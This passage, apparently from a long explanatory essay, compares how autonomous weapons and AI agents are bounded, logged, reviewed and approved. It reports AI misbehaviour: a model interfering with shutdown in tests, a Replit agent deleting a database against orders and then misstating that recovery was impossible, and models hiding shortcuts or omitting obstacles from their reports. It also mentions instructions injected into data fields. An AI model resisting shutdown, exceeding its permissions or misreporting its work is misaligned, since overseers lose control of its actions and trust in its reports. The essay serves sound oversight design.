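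The rule also gives a reason for defaults to change with time. Suppose the engineer certainly approves of the job at 11 p.m., and in each following hour there is a 0.5% chance that something changes that, such as a lawyer's email asking the company to keep all its records. The agent would have to stop permanent deletions after a little over two hours, but could keep archiving for almost four days. The rule therefore ends the more dangerous authority first, whereas an expiry time would end all of it at once.

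The simple version is too generous to the ship, because it charges 900 for holding fire whether or not the missile is real. If the object is an airliner, holding fire costs nothing. When $C$ arises only if the principal would have agreed to continue, the condition becomes

$$q < \frac{B + C}{B + C + H}$$

The agent's limit stays at about 1.1%, but the ship's falls from 48% to 33%. An officer who sets a default for air defence should use the second formula, since the main danger is that the supposed missile is something else.

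Estimating $q$ is the harder part. Nobody can tell a 1% chance of objection from a 2% chance, so the sensible default for actions like permanent deletion is not to take them. The system also shouldn't supply its own estimate in the middle of a job. The crew of the USS Vincennes greatly underestimated the chance that the aircraft was an airliner, and a language model's stated confidence is a poor guide to its reliability. A designer can instead sort actions into classes and set a default for each class beforehand, when there is time to think and someone can check the work.

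### An enemy who knows the default

In war, the enemy often causes the loss of contact, which the formula treats as chance. An enemy that knows a system's default behaviour can trigger it whenever it chooses by jamming the link. If a drone returns home when it loses contact, the enemy can remove it from the area without shooting it down. If a weapon continues its mission, the enemy can jam it and then present decoys that a human supervisor would have recognised.

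In December 2011, Iran captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone almost intact. An Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that specialists had jammed the drone's link so that it switched to autopilot, then fed it false satellite-navigation signals so that it landed in Iran as if at its home base. American officials blamed a malfunction, and many experts doubted the story. Even so, any system that returns home is vulnerable to this method, because it relies on a calculated position to get there.

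Keeping secret what a system will do when contact is lost can help, as Britain does with its letters of last resort to submarine commanders, but secrecy can also be a mistake. When the Soviet Union complained at the United Nations in 1958 about American bomber flights, the US government publicly explained its fail-safe procedure because it wanted the Soviets to know that the bombers would turn back unless they received an order to continue.

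In another article for the Modern War Institute, Burak Oktenli argues that a weapon should lose a permission as soon as the evidence for it fails, and regain it slowly. Suppose a loitering munition may attack only while it has a working link and reliable navigation. If it regains full permission the instant both return, the enemy can jam it in short bursts and so choose when it may attack. Before restoring permission, Oktenli would require evidence that stays good for a while, a second independent source, fresh input from an operator, or some combination of these. Engineers use the same principle, called hysteresis, in thermostats, which turn on and off at different temperatures so that they don't switch rapidly back and forth.

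Oktenli raises the objection that an enemy who knows that jamming narrows a weapon's permissions will jam all the time to stay safe. He answers that full authority on poor evidence "converts uncertainty into permission", and that the weapon should lose only the permissions whose basis has failed. It may lose permission to attack, for instance, but still be allowed to navigate, keep following a target, relay data or move to a waiting area.

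The answer is sound for a weapon near civilians, but the article plays down a drawback of slow recovery. If the munition needs 60 seconds of clean signal before it may attack again, and the enemy jams for 10 seconds in every 30, the gaps last only 20 seconds. The munition never regains permission to attack, so the enemy has neutralised it by transmitting a third of the time. Commanders may accept that for a munition hunting radars, but they can't for a ship under missile attack, which is why Oktenli lets the length of the delay depend on the mission.

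An attacker may also deliberately cut off an AI agent's contact with its overseers. If the agent treats an unanswered question as a yes, an attacker who controls the company's email server can get any request approved by deleting it. If the agent stops when it gets no answer, the same attacker can disable a security agent by deleting its messages. The safest arrangement is to let an agent act without an answer only when the action would do little harm if an attacker had caused the silence. For example, a security agent might keep a suspicious account locked while it waits for an answer, but not erase it.

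### An agent whose question goes unanswered

At 1 a.m. the database agent finds 40 pairs of records with the same name and address but no dates of birth. It texts the engineer to ask whether to merge them, and gets no reply.

The agent could wait for an answer. This does little harm if it holds back only the 40 pairs, but if it halts the whole job over one question, the engineer will find only a third of the work done in the morning and is likely to approve everything in advance next time. The answer may also be out of date when it arrives. If the engineer replies "yes" at 7 a.m., that approval refers to the records as they were at 1 a.m., and a colleague may have corrected some of them since. Under Oktenli's rule for weapons, which applies here too, a permission should lapse if the facts it rested on change before the action. The agent's authority ended at 5 a.m. in any case, so the merges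 need a short new run with its own limits.

The agent could do reversible work in the meantime, such as flagging the pairs and reformatting addresses while keeping the originals. This is usually the best choice, but undoing 5,000 changes that later changes depend on may take longer than the original job. And if the agent needs to know something that affects all the later work, such as whether a household counts as one customer or two, continuing on a guess would only produce more work to undo.

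The remaining option is to stop when a regular signal from a human ceases. Railways have long done this with a dead man's switch. The driver holds down a pedal or handle, and the brakes come on if it is released. The switch works only if the signal shows that somebody is in control. In 2003 a train driver near Waterfall in Australia had a heart attack, and the weight of his legs apparently kept the pedal down. The train derailed at speed, killing seven people.

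The software equivalent is an engineer who must confirm every two hours that the agent's job may continue. If a laptop sends the confirmation automatically, it shows only that the laptop is on. But if the engineer must send it personally, the job will stop at 1 a.m. every night because the engineer is asleep. A colleague on the night shift could take over the duty, or a missed confirmation could remove only the agent's riskier permissions, so that it stops merging records but keeps reformatting addresses.

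Developers' published guidance combines these options. The September 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, requires every grant of autonomy to include a shutdown timer. At a set time or condition, the model and any sub-agents must stop, and the model must confirm that they have. It may not extend the timer without a user's explicit approval. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models puts more weight on getting work done. On long tasks, Claude should look for ways to avoid losing time to waiting, such as by finding a way to ask a person its question or by making its choices clear and reversible. It should be most willing to pause just before a potentially destructive action.

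Claude Code's auto mode also has a fixed default for lost contact. If the approving model blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in total, the software stops the agent and asks the user. If the agent is running without a user interface, the software can't ask anyone, so it ends the session. Counting refusals is crude, but the agent can't avoid the default by arguing.

There is less test evidence on what AI agents do when nobody replies than on whether they ask for clarification or accept being shut down. In Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification on the most complex tasks more than twice as often as users interrupted it. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show what the agent would have done if the user had never replied. In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies risky AI behaviour, tested whether models would let a computer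 shut them down partway through a set of maths problems. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instruction to allow it, and in 7 of 100 when it did.

That model is old by the standards of late 2026, and the setting was artificial. Still, an instruction that fails in 7% of runs is too unreliable to serve as a dead man's switch, so the part that stops the agent should be outside the model, such as the server that stops renewing the agent's token. A company can test the rest with little effort by giving the agent a copy of the database and a job that is bound to raise a question, leaving the question unanswered overnight, and checking what the agent did.

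## Records and review afterwards

To find out what the agent did about its unanswered question, somebody has to read a record of the night. Armed forces also review the actions of weapons and officers they couldn't reach. A review comes too late to prevent the harm it examines, such as the deaths of three airmen in the Patriot accidents of 2003. But it can establish who made which decision, so that somebody can answer for it. It can also show what to change before authority is granted again. For example, an engineer who reads about a bad merge can tighten the rule for duplicates before the next run. A review can't deter the radar munition, but it may deter carelessness in the people who launch it, because a commander who expects an inquiry has a reason to set the bounds carefully.

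The engineer can separate the father's and son's details again in the morning if the record of the merge includes both as they were beforehand, but no record makes it possible to undo a strike on a ship that the munition misidentified as an air-defence radar.

A reviewer may have an instrument's record, an actor's own account, or both. An instrument's record is data that a device stores automatically, such as radar tapes or a database's change log. An actor's account is what the officer or agent reports about the events. Both can be wrong, but a radar's readings aren't affected by what the crew expects to see.

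### The tapes of the USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that fighters also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. It flew towards the ship and didn't answer warnings. About 20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided to fire, a crew member began reporting that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might.

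The ship's Aegis system had recorded the airliner's position, height and identification signals second by second, and every button the console operators pressed. The Navy had the tapes carried by hand to a laboratory in Virginia, under a documented chain of custody. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the tapes showed that the airliner had climbed continuously from take-off until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. It was inside its assigned airway and transmitting a civilian code. The ship's report to headquarters after the engagement contradicted the tapes.

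The false reports came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, whose console would have shown the aircraft's altitude increasing. Three other crew members supported him, though the investigators couldn't tell whether they had reached that belief independently. The tapes and the testimony differed so much that the investigators sent for a psychiatrist and a physiologist. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, accepted their explanation that stress and fatigue had distorted the coordinator's perception. Someone who is certain that an attack is under way may honestly misread any data that don't fit. If the inquiry had relied on interviews alone, it would have had four crew members agreeing that the aircraft was descending, and no tapes to show that it was climbing.

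The tapes were less useful for explaining why the captain fired, because no instrument had recorded how much weight he gave each report. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had the same data but thought the report was unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft was close, silent and still approaching.

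Crist and Crowe also disagreed about who was responsible. Crist censured the officer who had passed reports of a descent to the captain without checking them on the console in front of him. The officer said, "I had no reason to doubt them." Crowe found no culpable conduct on board, blamed mainly Iran, and recommended withdrawing the censure, which the Secretary of Defense then did. Crowe's view may be fair to a crew under fire, but the US military was judging itself, and the investigators did not have the airliner's flight recorder or wreckage. American officials also said in 1988 that the ship had been in international waters, but four years later Crowe acknowledged that it had been in Iranian waters. Outsiders can make only limited use of an accurate record if its owner decides which parts they see.

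The corrections were less controversial. The large screens the captain was watching could not show altitude in real time, so Crowe recommended examining a way to label a contact "ascending" or "descending" and doing more work on how Aegis displays vital information. The tapes had shown that the crew misunderstood the situation even though the ship's sensors were right, which suggested problems with the displays and the procedures for confirming reports.

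### The after-action review

Since the 1970s, the US Army has held after-action reviews of exercises and operations, whether or not anything went wrong. Soon afterwards, the people who took part meet to discuss what they planned, what happened, why the two differed, and what to keep or change next time. A facilitator asks the questions, and junior soldiers may contradict their officers. At the National Training Center in California, laser equipment registers simulated hits and trackers log where each vehicle went. These records can correct a platoon leader who misremembers where the platoon was.

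The Army tells leaders not to use after-action reviews to grade or punish, because soldiers who expect punishment stop admitting mistakes. For a similar reason, the US Air Force uses two boards after serious accidents. A safety board can promise witnesses confidentiality so that they speak freely, while a separate board collects evidence for legal and public use.

Reviews of this type seem to improve performance. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) pooled 46 samples with 2,136 participants and found that debriefs improved performance by about 25% on average compared with control groups. Most of the participants could apply what they had learned the next time.

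An AI agent usually can't carry lessons from one run to the next on its own. The model that runs the database agent on Tuesday is unchanged from Monday, and it won't remember Monday's mistakes unless somebody writes them down where it will read them. Suppose the engineer finds that 14 of the night's 300 merges combined different people because the agent treated a shared name and address as proof of identity. Discussing the error with colleagues won't improve the next run, so the review has to end in a change to the instructions, permissions or tools, such as a check that refuses any merge without a matching date of birth.

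### The Senate committee's draft rule

American policy already favors keeping records but does not specify what they must contain. A 2023 Department of Defense directive requires the technologies and data sources in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be "auditable" by relevant personnel. It also makes the Pentagon's chief tester responsible for standards on collecting data once a weapon is in service. But two weapons could both count as auditable even if one stored every sensor reading and the other stored only the time of launch.

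The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for fiscal 2027 would require autonomous weapons to keep records of target-selection data and logic, Arms Control Today reports. It would also set up a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The committee took substantial parts of the text from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), as their bill is titled, would add human operators' actions to the record and require enough detail "to enable post-engagement review". Operators' actions matter because people may misreport correct data from the machine, as happened on the Vincennes.

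"Logic" is harder to store than data. A rule in an Aegis doctrine statement fits on one line, but the logic of a neural network that recognises radars can't be written out that way. A workable substitute is to keep the exact software version, the sensor data it received and its score for each possible target, so that engineers can rerun the software on the same data and test what would have changed the result. Kelly's bill also qualifies its list of requirements with the phrase "maximum extent practicable", which a manufacturer of cheap, disposable munitions could interpret loosely.

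The repository may be the more valuable of the two proposals, because near misses are far more common than accidents and nobody has died in them. If a Patriot crew sees a false missile track and holds fire, other crews can learn from it only if that crew reports it. Crews are more likely to report if the report can't be used against them. Civil aviation has worked this way since 1976, when NASA began collecting confidential reports from American pilots and controllers.

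None of this is law yet. The committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 9 on 10 June 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). In July, Senate Democrats blocked it in protest at the administration's handling of the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). The House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026). The next day, the Senate withdrew the motion to take up the committee's bill (BillTrack50, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's undated spending summary, *Defense, 2027*, cites the bill, S. 4784, rather than a law. Congress doesn't appear to have passed a final version by early December 2026.

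The records clause was not the obstacle to passing the bill. The weapons provisions largely follow a Democratic proposal that the Republican majority accepted, so similar language could well return if this bill fails. It would need a new bill, because unfinished legislation lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027. According to Arms Control Today, the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding by two-thirds for the office that would have to check whether the weapons work as expected.

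### What an agent's record should contain

A sufficient record lets a reviewer who wasn't there reconstruct each action and check it against the authority that the agent had at that moment. For one merge by the database agent, it could look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Authority in force | Permission list version 12, token valid until 2.20 a.m., job ends at 5 a.m. |
| Inputs | Both customer records exactly as the agent received them, with no dates of birth |
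| Action | The full request to merge record 4417 into record 9032 |
| Result | The database's confirmation, with copies of both old records |
| Time | 2.14 and 7 seconds, by the database server's clock |

Suppose the two records belong to a father and son, and the son complains a month later. The reviewer can see that the dates of birth were missing when the agent acted, and that version 12 of the permission list allowed merges based on name and address alone. The agent stayed within its authority, but the engineer's rule was too loose. If version 12 had required a date of birth, the software should have refused the request, and that check needs fixing. If the database held the dates but the agent's search didn't fetch them, the search tool needs fixing. All three faults produce the same wrong merge, and a reviewer couldn't distinguish them using a log that contained only "merged 4417 and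 9032".

The authority field, which records the agent's permissions when it acted, is easy to forget. If the engineer tightens those permissions at 9 a.m., a reviewer who sees only the current list will conclude that the agent broke a rule that didn't exist at 2.14. The mistake will also seem obvious to a reviewer who knows that the two customers were different people. To judge the agent fairly, the reviewer needs the recorded inputs, which show whether anyone could have known this from the records available that night.

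The record should also include refused requests and unanswered questions, which a list of successful actions would leave out. Refused requests show where the agent asked for more than its bounds allowed, and unanswered questions show where it needed a person.

The software around the model should write all of this, and the database should keep its own second list. The model shouldn't be able to edit either one. The software can save each request before carrying it out and add the result afterwards, so that a crash leaves an entry with no result instead of a gap. Storage isn't an obstacle, since at 10 kilobytes per action, all 2,000 actions would take up about 20 megabytes.

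Privacy is a better objection, because a complete record contains a copy of every customer detail the agent read, including any the company may later have to erase. The company can keep the copies in a separate, restricted store with its own deletion date and put only a reference to them in the main log. The company loses some evidence when the copies are deleted, so the deletion date should depend on how long a bad merge is likely to go unnoticed.

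### When the agent's own account is wrong

Asking the agent what it did can't replace most of this, because its account may be wrong. In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no more changes. The agent then told him the data could not be restored. Lemkin tried anyway and recovered the data, which he would have lost for good if he had accepted the agent's account.

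*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) gives more systematic evidence. During one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A reviewer who read only the reasoning would have concluded that shortcuts had fallen by more than half.

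The Army keeps punishment out of after-action reviews to avoid a similar effect. The mechanisms differ, because soldiers fear for their careers, while training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. In both cases, penalising what an account says makes it less informative without necessarily improving the conduct. Google cites the run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

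Accounts can also mislead by omission. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that its two new models did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

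For the database job, such an omission could be worse than a plain failure. Suppose the agent can't open the file of old orders it needs to confirm dates of birth. It carries on with names and addresses and reports in its morning summary that it has merged all the duplicates, so the engineer has no reason to look further. The tool log would contain the failed attempt to open the file, and a simple program could flag any error in the log that is missing from the summary.

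An agent's account is still worth keeping because it may be the only clue to why the agent chose one rule for duplicates over another, and a reviewer can read a summary far more quickly than 2,000 entries. The Vincennes investigators built a timeline from the tapes and then fitted the witnesses' statements into it, which made each disagreement visible. An engineer can do the same by storing the agent's explanation next to the tool record and labeling each.

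### How a hash chain exposes tampering

Chain of custody protected the Vincennes tapes because the Navy could account for who had held them. A digital log needs a different protection, since anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a visible trace. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short code of fixed length, and changing one letter of the text produces a completely different code. Each entry's code depends on the entry and on the code before it:

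$$h_k = H(h_{k-1}, e_k)$$

Here $e_k$ is entry number $k$, $h_k$ is its code, and $H$ is the hash function. The same construction lets a macaroon token accumulate restrictions.

In a toy version that a reader can check by hand, each entry is the number of merges in a batch. The chain starts at 5. Each new code is the previous code multiplied by 7, plus the entry, keeping only the last three digits.

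| Batch | Merges | Calculation | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 7 × 5 + 12 | 047 |
| 2 | 300 | 7 × 47 + 300 | 629 |
| 3 | 45 | 7 × 629 + 45 = 4,448 | 448 |

Suppose somebody changes 300 to 30 to hide the large second batch. When the engineer's software recalculates the chain, the first code is still 047, but the second comes out as 359 instead of 629. This mismatch shows that somebody changed the second entry or its code.

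A more careful forger recalculates every later code as well. The second becomes 359 and the third 558, and the altered log is consistent throughout. The engineer can detect the forgery only with a copy of the original final code, 448, kept out of the forger's reach. The logging software should therefore send the latest code to a separate server every few minutes. If it sends one every ten minutes, a forger can go undetected only by rewriting entries made since the last code was sent.

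The toy function is too weak for real use, because a forger could change the third entry from 45 to 935 to bring the final code back to 448. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, whose codes are 256 bits long, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same code.

A hash chain also doesn't ensure that log entries are true. If the agent writes its own log and leaves out the failed attempt to open a file, the chain won't expose the omission. It can reveal that somebody has removed an entry, but not what the entry contained. A hash chain is worth having only after the company has decided to have something other than the agent write the log.

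### The EU's logging duties

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is among the few laws that require AI systems to keep logs. This requirement applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job or loan applicants. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, notice substantial changes to the system and monitor how it operates. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise.

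The Act leaves most of the log's contents open. It sets exact requirements only for certain systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. For each use, the log must include the start and end times, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. These requirements cover inputs, time and human review fairly well, but not the authority in force.

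These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but as of December 2026 they do not yet apply to anyone. Amendments that the EU institutions agreed in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

Even then, the duties would not cover either of the invented cases. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, and tidying a customer database would normally not count as high-risk. The duties would probably cover an agent that ranked job applicants overnight. Six months may also be too short to catch some errors. If the database agent wrongly deleted old invoices, the company might not discover this until a tax inspection two years later.

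### Reading a sample

If a company runs an agent thousands of times a month, nobody will read every log. Reviewers have to choose a sample, and its size determines what they can expect to find. If a fault occurs in a share $f$ of runs and somebody reads $n$ runs chosen at random, the chance of seeing the fault at least once is $1 - (1 - f)^n$, the same formula as for at least one harmful action.

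If a fault occurs in 1% of runs, a reviewer who reads 100 runs has a 63% chance of finding it ($1 - 0.99^{100}$), so more than a third of such reviews would miss it.

| Runs read | Chance of finding a fault in 1% of runs | Chance of finding a fault in 0.1% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |

A sample with no faulty runs is weaker evidence than it seems. If 3% of all runs were faulty, a reviewer who checked 100 at random would still find no faults about one time in twenty.

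The formula also assumes that reviewers recognise the fault when they see it. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Reading logs afterwards is less hurried than approving live requests, but if reviewers did no better than the testers, their chance of finding a fault that occurs in 1% of runs by reading 100 runs would fall from 63% to about 13%. In that case, reading 50 runs attentively would be better than skimming 100.

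Random sampling is a good way to find common faults that do moderate damage, but a poor way to find rare disasters. A run that erases the customer database may happen only once in 10,000 runs and matter more than all the others together. Reviewers should therefore read every run that involved a permanent deletion, an unusual number of merges or a refused request, and take a random sample of the rest. The random sample is still necessary because the rules for picking suspicious runs cover only the faults that somebody has already imagined.

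### Lost and unread records

The radar munition destroys its own record when it hits something. The launcher can keep a copy of the authorised area, the time limit and the target library, so a reviewer could establish what the commander permitted. But the impact destroys the record of which signals the munition detected and why it selected one of them. The munition could transmit that record just before impact, but the enemy is jamming the link. A second drone could film the attack and fly home with the pictures, but this would add considerable cost. Near misses are even harder to recover. If the munition starts to dive at a weather radar, breaks off and later destroys a real target, reviewers won't know about the first dive.

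That weakness would limit the repository proposed by the Senate committee. The weapons that are hardest to supervise during an attack often leave the fewest records, so the repository would hold many reports from ships and air-defence batteries, which keep their recordings, and little about expendable drones. Commanders could partly make up for this in testing by firing munitions fitted with recorders and parachutes instead of warheads.

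An agent's record can be preserved, but it is often stored on a machine that the agent can change. If the agent wipes that machine by mistake, or an intruder takes control and wipes it, the explanation is lost too. Sending each entry to a separate system, where the agent's account can add entries but not alter them, prevents this. If that system stops responding, the agent should stop taking actions that would be hard to undo. An attacker could exploit this rule to interrupt the work, as with any default that stops an agent, but without it the agent could make permanent changes that nobody can trace.

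Unread records are probably the more common problem. On the Vincennes, the officer who misreported the airliner's altitude had the correct figure on the console in front of him, and nobody looked at it until the tapes reached Virginia. With a database, a delay in reading the log can make a repairable mistake permanent. If the engineer reads about the wrong merges at 7 a.m., the old copies still exist and nobody has used the new records. If the engineer reads about them six weeks later, the company may already have sent the son's bills to his father and deleted the old copies on schedule.

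Software can do much of the reading. A short program can compare totals with limits, list every refusal and check that each action fell within the authority recorded beside it. A second AI model can go through all 2,000 entries and flag merges that look odd. It should work from the tool record without the agent's explanation, for the same reason that Anthropic hides Claude Code's explanations from the model that approves its actions. A person still has to read what the software flags. Checking 300 merges takes 2.5 hours, and if nobody has that time on Thursday morning, Wednesday night's limit should be lower.

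## Approval before use and responsibility after harm

The limits that a commander or engineer sets depend on other people's earlier work. A commander who gives the radar munition two hours and a 20-by-20-kilometre box assumes that its clock works, that it can hold its position while the enemy jams satellite navigation, and that it mistakes a weather radar for an air-defence radar only about one time in twenty. Nobody can check this on the day of the launch, so someone has to test the munition beforehand, and someone senior has to decide that the results are good enough. This testing and approval also affect who can fairly be held responsible for any harm, because it is hard to blame a commander for a risk that nobody had measured.

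### Two approvals for one weapon

The U.S. Department of Defense's 2023 directive requires the armed forces to test autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons in realistic conditions, "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". In a test of the radar munition, testers playing the enemy would switch the radar off as the munition approached, copy the radar's signal with cheap transmitters in a nearby field, and jam the munition's navigation. Firing it at a single radar on an empty range would prove little. Testers also have to look for unplanned behaviour and show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves in service.

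Lawyers carry out a separate review. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires its members to determine whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States never joined that treaty but has reviewed its weapons under its own policy since 1974. The lawyers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether troops can direct it at a military target. A weapon with some lawful uses can pass, so the review doesn't establish that any particular attack is lawful. The lawyers also need the test results, because they can't judge whether the munition distinguishes between radars without knowing how often it misidentifies them.

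Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials at two stages. Before formal development begins, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. At that stage they can examine only a design and some plans, and they check that the design allows for human judgment, keeps to limits of time and area, and accounts for the risk to anything that isn't a target. Before fielding (putting the weapon into operational use), the under secretary for acquisition takes the research under secretary's place in the review. The three officials then require test results, trained operators, a completed legal review, and a way to notice later changes that could make the weapon fail.

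The directive exempts four categories of weapon from these senior approvals, though not from testing or legal review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode intended to be autonomous
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and fire only at equipment
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against equipment
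- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jammers

Scharre points out that the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles doesn't require the attack to be sudden or massed. It could therefore cover a gun on an uncrewed boat even when a person would have time to decide. Officials who rely on an exemption must document the reason before development and again before fielding. Scharre writes that before 2023, no step in the buying process required anyone to ask whether a weapon needed senior review. The radar munition fits none of the exemptions, because nobody supervises it and it uses lethal force to attack rather than defend.

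The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior approvals "in cases of urgent military need". *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a section of the U.S. defence act for fiscal 2026, now requires the Pentagon to tell Congress's defence committees about any waiver within 30 days. The notice must include a description of the weapon, the reason for the waiver and how long it should last. This may discourage careless waivers, but the armed forces could use the weapon for a month before Congress heard about it.

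### When an approved weapon needs approval again

An approval covers the weapon as officials reviewed it. Under the 2023 text, a modified weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that the earlier review no longer covers it. Scharre calls this addition particularly consequential. Human Rights Watch sees it as a possible answer to the complaint that early armed drones escaped proper review because they had entered service as unarmed surveillance aircraft.

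Some of these changes don't alter the weapon. Suppose officials approve the radar munition for a desert with few civilian radars, and a commander then wants to use it on a busy coast. The software is the same, but a 5% chance of misidentifying each civilian radar matters much more when there are twenty ships in the area. Similarly, if the enemy starts transmitting signals that resemble those of civilian radars, the original tests no longer reflect the conditions the munition faces.

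The directive doesn't define "substantially", so officials have some freedom to call a change minor. However, the directive has them compare the modified weapon with the one they approved. If they compared it with the previous version instead, a series of small updates could add up to a weapon nobody had reviewed.

### Criticisms and the Pentagon's reasons

No number of tests can guarantee how a weapon will behave, so the change from "ensure" to "provide sufficient confidence", which Scharre considers a softening, is defensible. Even if the munition chose correctly in all 30 of its test firings, its true error rate could still be 10%, since a weapon with that error rate would pass all 30 about 4% of the time ($0.9^{30}$). To rule out an error rate of 1% with similar confidence, testers would need about 300 firings without a mistake, which few armies would pay for. The main weakness of the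 new wording is that it doesn't quantify "sufficient". The directive tells the under secretary for research to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but sets none itself.

Outsiders also can't tell how often the senior review happens. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. Breaking Defense noted that this could mean either that no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or that any that did had received a waiver. Human Rights Watch reports that an official declined to discuss individual weapons at a briefing in January 2023, and a spokesperson gave DefenseScoop (2023) much the same answer that September. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the department as largely unforthcoming. The Pentagon has good reason to hide a weapon's weaknesses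 from an enemy, but it could publish the yearly number of reviews and waivers without revealing them.

Human Rights Watch also objects to the new definition of an unintended engagement because it worries that the definition covers attacks on the wrong target but not unintended damage from attacks on the right one. The Pentagon official at the briefing replied that the drafters had meant to broaden the term. The full definition still includes unacceptable collateral damage, so this objection is much weaker than the one about secrecy.

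The Pentagon explained the 2023 revision mainly as an update for new technology. Horowitz told Breaking Defense (2023) beforehand that the directive's "fundamental approach" remained sound. The revision ordered in June 2026 has a different purpose. The White House memorandum says earlier rules slowed the adoption of AI while competitors moved ahead, though it also calls for rigorous testing. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator and former Marine, warned the Secretary of Defense that rewriting the directive in 90 days might shorten testing. He also asked whether an enemy could trick a hastily fielded weapon into harming civilians in an allied country so that the ally would close its bases to American forces.

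Arms Control Today reports a proposed two-thirds cut to the Pentagon's operational test office but gives no reason for it. The office oversees the standards for realistic tests and judges whether the weapons under its oversight have met them. The cut may matter more than any change of wording, because three senior officials can't judge a weapon on the evidence unless somebody independent of the programme has produced that evidence. When Secretary Pete Hegseth reduced the office's staff by about half in May 2025, he said that a review had found redundant work, which may be true of some of what it does.

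### How an AI agent reaches its users

Most AI agents go through no comparable process. A developer tests a new model for dangerous abilities such as hacking and for bad behaviour such as cheating on tasks, publishes some of the results, and decides for itself whether to release the model. Outside bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also test some models. None of this testing covers the database agent, because the agent doesn't exist until the company connects the model to its customer records, gives it tools and writes its instructions. The company may later add a tool or reword an instruction in an afternoon.

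The model an agent runs on can also change. Before switching models, a company that relies on the agent's morning summary would want to know whether the new model leaves obstacles out of its reports more often, as OpenAI's November 2026 models did in two tests.

Outside checks on developers are now starting in the United States. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The deadline puts into practice voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so an auditor hired on time may have to wait a month for them. Pentagon officials can keep a weapon out of service, but an audit is not an approval, and an auditor normally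 reports to the company that pays for the audit.

### A substantial change to an agent

The Pentagon's five kinds of change all have counterparts in the database job.

| What changes | Radar munition | Database agent |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | New software for recognising signals | New model version or reworded instructions |
| Mission | Attacking radio relays as well as radars | Emailing customers as well as tidying records |
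| Environment | A busy coast instead of a desert | The live database instead of a test copy |
| Targets | New entries in the target library | Invoices as well as customer records |
| Countermeasures | Decoys that copy a radar's signal | Instructions to the agent that an attacker hides in an address field |

The company still has to decide which of these changes are substantial. Under the EU's AI Act, a change to a high-risk system is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. The database agent probably isn't high-risk, but the company could use the same definition. It would have to write down what it had assessed, which many companies don't do.

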